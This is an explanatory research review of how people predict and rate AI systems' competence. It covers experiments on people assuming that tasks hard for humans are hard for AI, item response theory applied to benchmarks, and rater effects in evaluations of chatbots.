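| Partner | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random person | 16 points | 11 points |
| ChatGPT | 13 points | 5 points |

The extra penalty for failing an easy problem was the smallest of the four effects, and was about half as large for ChatGPT as for a person. Participants still assumed that problems harder for people are also harder for ChatGPT.

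### Sixty rounds of delegation

Projection would be a minor problem if people stopped doing it after some experience. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with two sets of problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI system solved 66% of both, so the best policy is to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI.

Under the Rasch formula, someone who assumes that problems are as hard for an AI system as for people will not keep using it only for hard problems. Suppose Nadia starts that way and sees the AI solve 66% of the hard problems, where people solve 23%. Under her assumption, its ability must be about 1.9 units higher than theirs and it should solve 96% of the easy problems, so she gives it those as well. If she had tried it only on easy problems, she would have concluded that it was about 0.6 units less able than people and would solve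 only 14% of the hard ones, so she would not have used it for either kind.

Participants chose between a random person and the AI 60 times, and after each choice they saw whether their pick had succeeded. They then chose who would solve ten more problems from each set. For 59 participants, the AI had a name (Morgan), a human-like logo and text that appeared as if someone were typing it. For the other 58, it was described as a "black box", which the researchers expected to weaken projection.

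In the final choice, 55% of the first group and 73% of the second chose the best policy, while 34% and 15% used the AI for everything. Most participants in both groups therefore avoided the all-or-nothing mistake, which means that they either did not project fully or had stopped doing so by the end. Participants also had little reason to look for a better policy than using the AI for everything, which would solve about 13.2 of the 20 problems on average, compared with 14.4 under the best policy.

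The effect of the description is harder to interpret. Describing the AI as a "black box" also lowered participants' initial expectations of it, which could by itself make them use it less, although the difference remained when the researchers controlled for those expectations. In an earlier, larger sample of 309 people, the black-box group was again less likely to use the AI for everything, but no more likely to choose the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that these participants had misjudged which set was harder for people, so they told the second sample that one set was grade-school level and the other high-school level.

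### Strange mistakes from a parenting chatbot

Their field experiment dealt with a different kind of human expectation. Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org, matches each question to a set of answers that people have checked, so when it fails, it gives a sound answer to the wrong question. A user who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one, or on which baby food is best. Neither answer helps, but a person is more likely to make the first mistake.

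The researchers selected five pairs of real conversations. In each pair, the user wanted the same thing and parents had rated both answers as equally useless, but they had rated one misunderstanding as much more reasonable than the other. The researchers then showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones. Half saw the reasonable mistakes and half saw the unreasonable ones.

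Confidence in the chatbot fell in both groups, but it fell 80% more among participants who had seen unreasonable mistakes. Participants then chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles. The chatbot was chosen by 49% of those who had seen reasonable mistakes and 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Within three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second had asked the chatbot a question. The choice of link is the more reliable result, because those percentages represent only about 15 and 6 people.

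This experiment varied how human the errors looked, not how easy the questions were, so it supports the general idea of projection more than the claim about easy tasks. It is also less clear that the parents were mistaken, because they had seen only five answers from an unfamiliar chatbot, and a bizarre misunderstanding might well indicate that it would misread their own questions. Dreyfuss and Raux can call the inference misleading because they knew that most of Dewey's answers were useful. Raux suggests in the MIT IDE interview that developers could train models to avoid the mistakes that damage trust most. Such training could also make the remaining mistakes look more sensible without making them rarer.

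### Bidding after easy and hard errors

If people assume that AI finds the same tasks hard as humans do, they should pay less to use a system that fails at easy tasks than one that fails at hard tasks. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction in a preregistered experiment with 577 Americans. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from a chain of three boxes to seven boxes with a fork. The tool failed at one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

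Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. People do best under this procedure by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them.

| What participants had seen | Average bid |
|---|---|
| One error in ten | $0.27 |
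| Three errors | $0.24 |
| Five errors | $0.21 |
| Errors on the simplest diagrams | $0.23 |
| Errors on the most complex diagrams | $0.25 |

More errors reliably lowered the bids. Whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams changed the bids by only about one cent after rounding, a difference that could be due to chance.

Easy errors seem to affect what people do as well as what they say. The parents who saw strange mistakes acted differently when they chose a link, and participants in the mathematics experiment had a reason to predict carefully because they earned money for accuracy. Anthis and colleagues found that participants' ratings of how useful AI is to them fell significantly more after easy errors, but these ratings were about AI in general, with statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity". The result (p = 0.036) also comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided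 test would give about 0.07.

The two studies may not disagree. An extra penalty of 5 percentage points, as in the mathematics experiment, would be worth 2.5 cents on a $0.50 reward. The bidding experiment measured the difference with a standard error of about a cent, so it cannot rule out an effect of that size. Bids also responded only weakly to evidence in general. Someone who cared only about average winnings, and expected the tool to do as well as before, would bid $0.45 after one error in ten and $0.25 after five. Actual bids fell by 6 cents instead of 20. A low bid could also reflect a dislike of gambling or, because participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, doubts about their own skill. The "hard" diagrams were slower for people to draw but not very difficult, whereas 77% of people failed the problems in the hard-failure condition of the mathematics experiment.

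Anthis and colleagues propose another explanation, that people don't mind strange errors if they can learn the pattern. They distinguish alignment, meaning that a tool fails where people expect it to, from clarity, meaning that people are sure where it fails. A calculator, for example, has clarity because everyone knows what it can do, even though it is nothing like a person. In their experiment the diagrams appeared in order of difficulty and participants saw a summary at the end, so learning that the tool failed at simple diagrams was about as easy as learning that it failed at complex ones. A participant who had learned that it failed at simple diagrams would bid less for those and more for complex ones, and an average over all bids could hide the change. In the mathematics experiment, participants had seen only one result before they revised their predictions, which is too little to reveal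 a pattern. The researchers thought of this explanation after seeing the results, and recommend testing it by varying how easy the pattern is to learn.

There is some evidence that people can use such patterns when someone points them out. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) found that teaching people which kinds of question a model often gets wrong helped them anticipate its errors. The teaching did not make them more accurate when they worked with the model, possibly because knowing that a model will get a question wrong does not help someone who can't answer it either. Patterns may also become harder to teach as models improve. On a set of school mathematics problems, the study found five skills on which GPT-3.5 was wrong at least a third of the time, and these accounted for 38% of its errors. For the newer GPT-4o, it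 found only one such skill, which accounted for 11% of its errors.

### Expecting AI to choose as people do

Some tasks have no right answer, such as deciding how much to give away. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports a January 2025 experiment on whether people expect AI systems to share human preferences. The 300 participants first made nine decisions about risk, waiting, generosity and strategy, with small sums of real money at stake. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for predictions within 10% of GPT-4o's average choice.

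| Decision | People chose | People predicted for the AI | GPT-4o chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always pays more | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine decisions, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. He and colleagues score this from 0, where the prediction equals the human choice, to 1, where it equals the AI's, and the scores range from 0.08 to 0.20. The scale measures only distance, not direction, so the bet scores 0.15 even though people predicted that the AI would bet more than they did and it actually bet much less.

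Participants also expected the AI to resemble them. Someone who gave away 10 tokens more than average predicted that the AI would give about 3.5 more. Generous participants also predicted a generous AI in a tenth problem, which they had never faced themselves, so memory of their own answers does not fully explain the tendency. It was not clearly weaker among participants who used AI more often.

In September 2025, the researchers asked 300 new participants to predict other people's choices instead of GPT-4o's. These participants relied on their own choices about as much as the earlier participants had, but their average predictions were far more accurate. A person's own generosity is at least some evidence of how generous other people are, but it was a poor guide to how generous GPT-4o would be.

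He and colleagues show in a theoretical model that this mistake can make a better AI system worse for its user. Suppose Nadia has to decide how much to donate to an unfamiliar charity. If she guesses, her average loss is 1. She can also study the charity, which takes effort, or leave the choice to an AI system. The loss is the square of the error, and the system's choice is off by 2.1 units. Nadia notices only half of that error, so she expects a loss of 1.05², or about 1.10, and does not use the system. An improved version is off by 1.9 units. She now expects a loss of about 0.90, and lets the system decide whenever the effort of studying the charity would be a greater loss to her than that. Her actual loss is 3.61, much more than if she had guessed. As with the two mathematics models, the harm comes from using the system more.

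### More able than people, yet like them

People expected ChatGPT to solve more problems than a person would, but they expected the problems that are hard for people to be hard for ChatGPT too. These beliefs are compatible because the Rasch formula has separate terms for ability and difficulty. Nadia can believe that an AI system is far more able than Tom and that each problem is as hard for it as for him. She then expects the system to have a better chance than Tom of solving each problem, but ranks the problems in the same order for both.

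As difficulty rose, participants' predictions fell less steeply for ChatGPT than for a person. Participants may have only partly assumed that what is hard for people is hard for ChatGPT, or they may have fully assumed it but considered ChatGPT very able. The second explanation also fits the trivia results. To separate the two, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the 10% of participants who were most optimistic about the random person. These participants' predictions for the person fell by 0.35 points for each extra percentage point of people who fail, close to the 0.32 points for ChatGPT. Much of the flatter slope therefore seems to come from higher expectations of ChatGPT, and less of it from a belief that different things are hard for a machine.

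Being more able does not imply having different preferences. Nadia may think an AI system is much better than she is at working out the odds of a bet and still expect it to risk about as many tokens as she would.

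## Whether human ideas of difficulty fit AI systems' test results

Most models of competence judgement assume that tasks rank in the same order of difficulty for everyone, and that a partner's ability stays the same while the judge learns about it. Both assumptions work fairly well for people answering trivia questions. They are less reliable for AI systems, and test results show where they fail.

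### A wrong scale or a wrong rule

Suppose Nadia's quiz includes a physics question and a photograph in which contestants have to count the coffee mugs. For people, the physics is hard (difficulty 2) and the counting is easy (−2), while for an AI system the difficulties are reversed. Nadia initially thinks the system is equally likely to be strong (ability 1) or weak (−1), and then sees it answer the physics question correctly. The table shows the chance she then gives it of counting the mugs correctly. Under the faulty rule in the last column, any correct answer counts as proof that a partner is strong.

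| Difficulties Nadia uses | Bayes' rule | Faulty rule |
|---|---|---|
| Those for the AI system | 17% | 27% |
| Those for people | 92% | 95% |

Based on that one answer, the best prediction is a 17% chance that the system will count the mugs correctly. If Nadia uses the human difficulties, she predicts 92% without making any mistake in her reasoning. If those difficulties were right for the system, success on a hard question would be good evidence of strength, and a strong partner would nearly always count the mugs correctly. When she knows what is hard for the system, the faulty rule adds only 10 points. This case is extreme because the human and system orders of difficulty are exact opposites. Other faulty rules could also cause larger errors.

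Nadia's wrong prediction alone doesn't show which mistake she made. An experimenter could find out by telling her which questions are hard for the system. If her predictions then become accurate, her scale was wrong, and if they don't, her rule was wrong. The experimenter could also ask her to predict Tom's results, since a faulty rule would mislead her about him too. In the trivia experiments, people's average predictions about strangers were close to the truth, so a wrong scale is the more likely cause when people mispredict an AI system, unless they reason differently about machines.

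### People and machines on the same quiz questions

The Rasch formula allows only one order of difficulty. If a history question is harder than a science question, every performer has a better chance on the science question. Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024), in *Do great minds think alike?*, dropped this restriction. They fitted a model called CAIMIRA to more than 300,000 answers from about 70 AI systems and 155 experienced quiz players. It gives each performer several skills:

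p = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ r_k × (s_k − d_k)))

Here s_k is the performer's level of skill k, d_k is the question's difficulty on that skill, and r_k is the skill's relevance to the question. The relevances add up to 1, and Σ denotes the sum over all the skills.

Suppose Tom has a level of 2 at working out indirect clues and 0 at recalling events, while an AI system has 0 and 2. On a question that depends 90% on clues and 10% on events, with a difficulty of 1 on both, Tom has a 69% chance of answering correctly and the system has a 31% chance. On a question of the same difficulty that depends 10% on clues and 90% on events, their chances swap. The first question is easier for Tom and the second is easier for the system, so no single order of difficulty could describe both.

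Five skills described the real answers well enough that adding more barely improved the predictions. Human players and large language models such as GPT-4 Turbo both did well on science questions. The humans did best on questions that describe a character or event indirectly, without naming anyone. The models often did better on history questions that clearly stated what to identify, such as who died from a crossbow bolt while besieging a particular castle.

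The human lead on indirect questions is somewhat uncertain. Most players had answered only a few dozen questions, so the researchers combined the 155 people into 20 "human agents". Fifteen of these agents each pooled 5 to 15 players, usually settling disagreements by majority vote. Pooling may have raised the human scores, and Gor and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 Turbo matched individual players on these questions. The questions had also been public since 2011, so the models may have been trained on some of them.

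The order of difficulty within each quiz question is also partly built into the human results. Each question reveals its clues one at a time, from hard to easy, and if a player answered correctly after the third clue, the researchers counted the player as correct after the fourth and fifth too. The different skill profiles across questions are better evidence that different things were difficult for people and for the AI systems of 2024.

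### Whether AI systems share an order of their own

If the same questions were hard for all AI systems, people could learn a second scale of difficulty, separate from the human one, and apply it to every AI system they used. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) examines the answers of 1,000 openly available models to the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. The researchers split the models into two random halves and estimated each question's difficulty separately in each half. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.992.

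The agreement between the random halves shows that the average order of difficulty is stable, but a particular system may still depart from it. The 1,000 models include only 50 combinations of model family and size, so many are closely related. Each random half contains much the same mixture of families, so the halves would agree even if different questions were hard for different families. Splitting the models by family would be a stricter test.

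Comparing the machine order with the human one requires both people's difficulty judgements and AI results for the same questions. ReliabilityBench, a 2024 benchmark, was designed for this comparison. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), it uses 401 questions on subjects such as arithmetic, geography and science, each in 27 prompt versions, and 189 people in the United States and Britain took part. The data do not identify individual participants, so they yield an average human order. One user's order may be much less accurate, as single estimates of difficulty were in the trivia research. Nadia may therefore be wrong about what is hard for Tom before she considers the AI system.

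On the school mathematics problems that Dreyfuss and Raux used, how hard a problem was for humans barely predicted whether the 2023 version of ChatGPT would get it wrong. This mismatch is milder than the one in Nadia's example, where the order of difficulty was reversed, and the result comes from one old system and one kind of test.

Measurement error in either one can also make the human and machine orders of difficulty look more different than they are. If the true correlation between human and machine difficulty were 0.8, but half of the variance in the machine estimates were noise, the observed correlation would be only about 0.57, even with perfect human estimates.

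Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how well item response theory (IRT) methods work on AI benchmark data. Psychologists developed the standard methods for tests with many test-takers and relatively few questions. AI benchmarks usually cover few AI systems and have far more questions, and the systems' abilities may form clusters instead of a bell curve. The researchers took question characteristics and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and simulated results under three IRT models. Because they knew the true values behind these results, they could check how accurately four estimation methods recovered them under 18,000 sets of conditions.

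Classical estimation methods can become impossible to run on large benchmarks. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a standard program called mirt returned no usable result with 2,000 or 5,000 questions. Methods designed for large data sets did run, but their rankings and their estimates for individual questions could be unreliable when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve. Adding models improved the question estimates but made little difference to the ability estimates. A study of whether machines share people's sense of difficulty therefore needs many models, even if a study that only scores a few systems does not.

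Ability estimates also depend on the formula used. *Position* (2025), a paper on what AI evaluations mean by capability, points out that two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates. Suppose a test has two questions with a slope of 2 and two with a slope of 0.5. Model A answers only the first pair correctly, and model B only the second. Both score 50%, but an IRT model with slopes weights each correct answer by its slope. A's total is 4 and B's is 1, so A gets the higher ability estimate. The Rasch model would rate them equally, as would a user who counts successes.

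### How closely skills go together

Participants in the trivia study expected an AI partner that was strong in one subject to be strong in others. Benchmark results partly support this expectation. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on 172 language models and 22 benchmarks, in which carefully chosen samples of 1% to 18% of the questions were enough to recover benchmark accuracy to within 2%. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which covers 192 models and eight safety benchmarks, reports predicting performance from 1% to 3% of the questions. Both results require that a model's success on some questions be related to its success on others.

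*Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) finds that the same model can rank very differently on different benchmarks, even ones meant to test similar capabilities. This is compatible with findings that benchmark scores correlate, because a correlation depends on which models and questions the researchers include. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that tests correlate when their questions cover a wide enough range of difficulty to separate the performers.

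The range of models compared also affects how strongly skills in different subjects correlate. Suppose a model's skill in each subject is its general strength plus a strength or weakness specific to that subject, and the specific part has a standard deviation of 1. If general strength has a standard deviation of 3 among all models, from tiny to leading ones, any two subjects would correlate at 0.9. If that standard deviation is 0.5 among the leading models alone, the correlation would be only 0.2, even though each model's skills are as uneven as before.

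Results in history are therefore a good guide to astronomy if Nadia is choosing between a small old model and a leading one, but they may be nearly useless if she is choosing between two leading models. Even with a correlation of 0.9, she would not know which astronomy questions the better model is likely to miss. Researchers have begun to build tools for finer distinctions, including BenchMIRT, developed by the AI research institute Ai2. It uses multidimensional IRT to separate the capabilities that a single benchmark mixes together.

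### A partner that changes

A person's knowledge of a subject usually changes little in a month, but an AI system may keep its name while the model behind it changes. Truong and colleagues note that developers update models weekly or continuously, so an ability estimate may be out of date by the time it is published. Users may not notice such a change, but test results can reveal it. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports using IRT to tell when models had been changed "under the hood".

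A Bayesian judge can allow for updates to an AI system by becoming less certain of its ability after each one. Suppose Nadia's estimate of a system's ability has a standard deviation of 0.3, and she believes that an update typically changes ability by 0.5 in either direction. After an update, the standard deviation should rise to about 0.58. Her earlier evidence then counts for about a quarter as much as before, and she should give much more weight to new results. She may also have to relearn which tasks are hard for the system, because an update can improve some skills more than others.

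The same model can also score differently depending on the wording of the prompt, the rules for marking answers and the tools available. *Lifting the Benchmark Iceberg with Item-Response Theory* attributes much of the variation in model rankings to implementation choices that can't be seen from the reported scores.

Truong and colleagues give an example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the marking accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00" for the same question. About 8.8% of the questions had some kind of error. They report that removing these questions moved DeepSeek-R1 from ninth to second place out of 11. The size of this jump is doubtful. The model's printed score rises from 80.9% to 94.6%, but removing 8.8% of the questions could raise it to 88.7% at most, unless the researchers also marked other answers differently. Still, the dollar example shows how a system can appear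 to fail an easy problem that it has solved.

### Simple questions in late 2026

A language model's output is usually partly random, so a system can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, all at Google, measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) on questions that are easy for people. They wrote 544 prompts in 136 families of four closely related versions. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. To pass a family, a model must answer all four versions correctly on each of four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total.

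The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but passed only 85.8% of the families on average. All five could solve every family when given several attempts, so they were evidently capable of the tasks but inconsistent.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with a single-try accuracy of 97.8% and passes on 92.4% of the families (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). If its errors had fallen at random, it would have passed only about 70% of the families, since 0.978 to the 16th power is 0.70. Its errors must therefore have been concentrated in certain families. This is encouraging for anyone trying to judge the system, because concentrated errors, unlike random ones, form a pattern that people can learn.

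Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, attributes 31% of wrong answers to misjudged positions, directions or paths and 23% to miscounted objects. Since 316 of the prompts included an image and 228 were text only, the models must have made mistakes at least about twice as often on prompts with images. More time to reason also helped much less with images than with text and symbols.

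These results do not show how often AI systems fail at simple tasks in general, because the researchers looked for failures. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so one error in 20 answers was enough. The later models' high scores may therefore reflect both real progress and flukes among the original errors. The researchers also tested the models without outside tools, so a chatbot that can search the web or run code might do better or worse.

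The results also don't show that people are more reliable. Faisal reports that four human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models' scores. An original question stayed in the test only if at least three of the four raters answered it correctly. There is no human figure for 16 correct answers in a row. If the raters' errors were random, they would do this about 21% of the time, but someone who has understood a question will usually get it right again, so the true figure is probably higher.

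The best models no longer do worse than people on a single try at these simple questions, even though the researchers selected the questions for AI failures. Their performance is still uneven in ways that human difficulty does not predict. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues contrast the failures with AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A person who could contribute to that work would almost never struggle to count mugs. Systems also differ considerably. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of the families, while the weakest of the 18 models passed only 18.6%, so experience with one AI system may be a poor guide to how consistently another will handle easy tasks.

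## What ratings of AI competence measure

In many studies, people rate an AI system, for example by scoring how competent it seemed from 1 to 7. Ratings are easier to collect than a long series of predictions, and people can rate work that has no answer key. But every rating depends partly on the person who gives it. Psychologists call this the rater effect and have studied it for about a century, because teachers, examiners and employers have long had to rate other people.

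*Introduction to Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (Eckes, 2023) notes that even expert raters often give different ratings to the same essay or work sample. *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003) covers five ways this happens. Some raters are lenient or severe with everyone, and some are severe only with certain people. Others stay near the middle of the scale or rate erratically. The fifth is the halo effect, in which a general impression, or an impression of one quality, influences ratings of other qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920 after noticing that army officers' ratings of their men on separate qualities, such as intelligence and physique, agreed implausibly well.

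If Nadia likes an AI system's friendly manner, a halo effect might lead her to rate its astronomy and arithmetic more highly. High ratings on both don't prove that this has happened, because the system may be good at both. A better test is to vary something unrelated to competence and see whether the competence ratings change.

*Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (Han, Cui and Yasseri, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,157 people solved a visual puzzle in an online group game. An "AI manager" then named one player the best, and that player received a £0.50 bonus. Participants had read that the manager was either a strong problem-solver or a hesitant one, but they did not know that its pick was random. Whether a participant was picked explained about 6% of the variation in ratings of the manager's competence, while the description explained less than 1%.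 Participants who were picked also rated the manager as fairer, more trustworthy and a better leader, which is what a halo effect would produce. But some of them may have believed they had played best, which would have given them a reason to take the manager's choice as evidence that it was a good judge.

### Cronbach's components of accuracy

When researchers know how good the partners are, they can check a rater's accuracy. An obvious measure is the average squared difference between the ratings and the truth. The psychologist Lee Cronbach criticised this measure in his 1955 paper *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"* because it mixes four kinds of error. He was writing about people judging other people, but the arithmetic is the same when they rate AI systems.

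Suppose Nadia estimates how often two AI systems succeed at two kinds of task.

| | Physics questions | Counting objects |
|---|---|---|
| System A, actual | 90% | 50% |
| System A, Nadia's estimate | 85% | 95% |
| System B, actual | 60% | 80% |
| System B, Nadia's estimate | 65% | 75% |

Her average squared error is 525, which is the sum of four parts:

- *Elevation* (100). Her estimates average 80%, while the true average is 70%. She overrates AI systems in general.
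- *Differential elevation* (100). She thinks A is better than B overall, by 90% to 70%. In fact both average 70%.
- *Stereotype accuracy* (100). She thinks counting is easier than physics for AI systems, by 85% to 75%. On average it is harder, by 65% to 75%.
- *Differential accuracy* (225). A is much better at physics and B is better at counting. Nadia misses this entirely, since she expects each system to do 10 points better at counting than at physics.

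If Nadia lowered all her estimates by 10 points, her error would fall by about a fifth, but she would still give the counting to A, which is worse at it.

Experiments on AI partners have examined different parts of this error. Participants in the trivia study who expected an unknown AI system to beat them by 3 points held a belief about elevation. The assumption that tasks hard for people are also hard for AI concerns stereotype accuracy. A study that reports only a total error, or only a correlation, can't show which of these beliefs was wrong.

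### Adding the rater to the Rasch model

Cronbach's method requires the true values, which nobody has for essays or for most work. Examiners therefore estimate rater effects from the ratings themselves. The many-facet Rasch model adds the rater's severity, c, to the ability and difficulty in the basic Rasch formula. For a rater who either passes or fails a piece of work,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − d − c)))

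If a system of ability 1 attempts a task of difficulty 0, a rater of average severity (0) passes its work 73% of the time. A rater of severity 1 passes it 50% of the time, and a lenient one of severity −1 passes it 88% of the time.

Most rating scales have more than two categories. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* gives the version for these, which in the letters used here is

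log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = a − d − c − f_k

P_k is the probability that the rater gives a k, P_(k−1) is the probability that the rater gives the rating one step lower, and f_k is how hard it is to earn a k rather than that lower rating. On a five-point scale, for example, raters may readily give a 4 but rarely give a 5.

With this model, researchers can compare a system rated mostly by severe raters with one rated mostly by lenient raters, as long as something links the two groups, such as a few raters who judged both systems. Without a link, adding 1 to the first system's ability and 1 to the severity of everyone who rated it would leave the model's predictions unchanged.

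The model also assumes that raters differ only in severity. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) points out that under this assumption every rater, however severe, is more likely to pass better students than worse ones. The assumption fails for people who rate one AI company's products higher out of loyalty or who are impressed by long answers.

### Three raters and three AI systems

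The social relations model, which the psychologist David Kenny developed for people who rate one another, makes room for such reactions. It splits each rating into five parts:

rating = average + rater + target + pairing + error

The rater part is how far one person's ratings are above or below everyone's average. The target part is the same difference for the ratings one system receives. The pairing part is how this rater responds to this system in particular. Suppose Nadia, Tom and their colleague Lena each rate three AI systems out of 10.

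| | System X | System Y | System Z | Rater's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 9 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Tom | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Lena | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| System's average | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Nadia gives Z an 8. The overall average is 6, Nadia's ratings average 2 points above that, and ratings of Z average 1 point below it, so her expected rating of Z is 7. The remaining point is either a special liking for Z or error. To find out which, the researchers would have to ask her to rate Z again after another task. If she liked Z in particular, the extra point should appear again.

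Suppose Nadia had rated only Z, Tom only Y and Lena only X. Their ratings would be 8, 6 and 4, which would rank the systems in the reverse order of their averages. Nobody could tell from Nadia's 8 whether Z is good, whether she rates every system generously, or whether she particularly likes this one.

Many studies of AI have each person rate one system. If the researchers randomly assign a large number of people to systems, lenient and severe raters spread out evenly and the systems' average ratings become comparable. Even with 27 people rating each system, if leniency varies as much as it does in the table, with a standard deviation of about 2 points, leniency alone gives the difference between two systems' averages a standard error of about half a point.

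Random assignment doesn't help explain why people who rated the same system disagree. In the trivia study, for example, generous raters could have produced some of the apparent belief that AI ability is general.

Lenient ratings of AI can also reflect a real belief about it. Nadia may have given the extra 2 points because she thinks AI systems are very capable, which would affect what she asks them to do, or only because she likes giving high ratings. Researchers could tell which by having her rate some people on the same scale.

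### One model under several descriptions

People usually hear something about an AI system before they use it. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested how much what people hear affects their ratings. They assigned 162 people in the United States to one of six models, three from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5) and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Before starting, each person saw a web page that gave a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page described the assigned model for a third of participants, a stronger model from the same family for another third, and a weaker one for the rest.

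Participants rated the model before and after using it, once for usefulness and ease of use and once for intelligence. These were the average ratings before use:

| Description | Usefulness and ease of use (1 to 5) | Intelligence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Understated | 3.96 | 4.79 |

Participants then worked with the model on three tasks: recreating a picture, writing a message to apply for a sales job, and inventing funny acronyms. Afterwards, ratings fell among those who had read an overstated description and rose among those who had read an understated one. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap between the two groups narrowed but did not close. Their main text includes a statistical test for the gap before use but not for the gap that remained.

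As in the trivia study, a remaining gap would not show that participants reasoned badly. As far as they knew, the web page was evidence, and three short tasks gave them little evidence to weigh against it.

The design may hide some of the description's effect. GPT-5 was the strongest OpenAI model in the study, so it could not be presented as a stronger one, and GPT-3.5 was the weakest, so it could not be presented as a weaker one. People who read an overstated description therefore used weaker models on average than people who read an understated one. If they noticed the weaker performance, they should have given lower ratings at the end. If their ratings were still higher, the difference would understate the description's effect.

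GPT-5 scored the quality of every submission, and the average rose by 0.44 standard deviations with each step up to a stronger model. The description of the model made no reliable difference to quality (0.14, p = 0.28), but it did seem to affect how people worked. On the acronym task, people who had read an overstated description sent more and shorter messages, and their submissions were about twice as close to the model's own wording as those in the understated group. This could be because the task was open-ended or, since it always came last, because the effect took time to build up.

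Morabito and colleagues also looked at what predicted the change in each person's ratings. In the table, a coefficient of 0.50 means that a predictor value one standard deviation higher goes with a change half a standard deviation higher.

| Predictor | Change in usefulness and ease of use | Change in intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Participant's gain in confidence at the tasks | 0.47 | 0.36 |
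| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Neither coefficient for quality differs reliably from zero. The researchers conclude that experience changes people's impressions but output does not, and that users are still rating the AI on how it was presented to them rather than on what it produces.

The first row is weaker support for this than it looks, because it concerns changes in ratings. If Nadia reads that she is getting an excellent model and it does excellent work, she has no reason to change her rating, however much she cares about quality. Some relation between quality and changes in ratings should still have appeared, since the strongest models could only match or beat their descriptions, but noise in the quality scores may have hidden it. GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.30 with those of human raters, about as well as the human raters agreed with one another. If 30% of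 the variance in the scores reflected real quality, a true correlation of 0.20 would be measured as 0.11.

The other two predictors have the opposite problem, since they come from the same person as the ratings they predict. Subtracting the first rating from the second removes Nadia's usual generosity, but not the effect of a good mood that started halfway through the session, which would raise her confidence, her sense that the model had met expectations and her final rating all at once. Saying that a model exceeded expectations is also close to saying that one's opinion of it has improved. Morabito and colleagues reply that participants answered the two questions at different times and on different scales. That reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it. The experiment is much more convincing about the effects of the descriptions, which the researchers assigned at random, than about why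 people changed their minds.

### Confident wording and long answers

An AI system's answers also contain cues that affect how competent it seems. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The researchers also knew the probability that the model assigned to its answer, which the participants could not see.

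The table shows how well each of these separated right answers from wrong ones. The figures are AUCs, for which guessing gives 0.5.

| Model and questions | Model's own probabilities | People reading its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal probabilities contained considerable information that was missing from their explanations. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not reliably better at spotting errors about it.

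Participants also overestimated how often the models were right, most clearly on the multiple-choice questions. This is probably in part because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 got only 55% and 50% of the multiple-choice questions right, so even a participant who knew how well these models do on ordinary questions would have overestimated them here. The choice of questions could help explain the error in the average estimate (elevation, in Cronbach's terms), but not why participants could hardly tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

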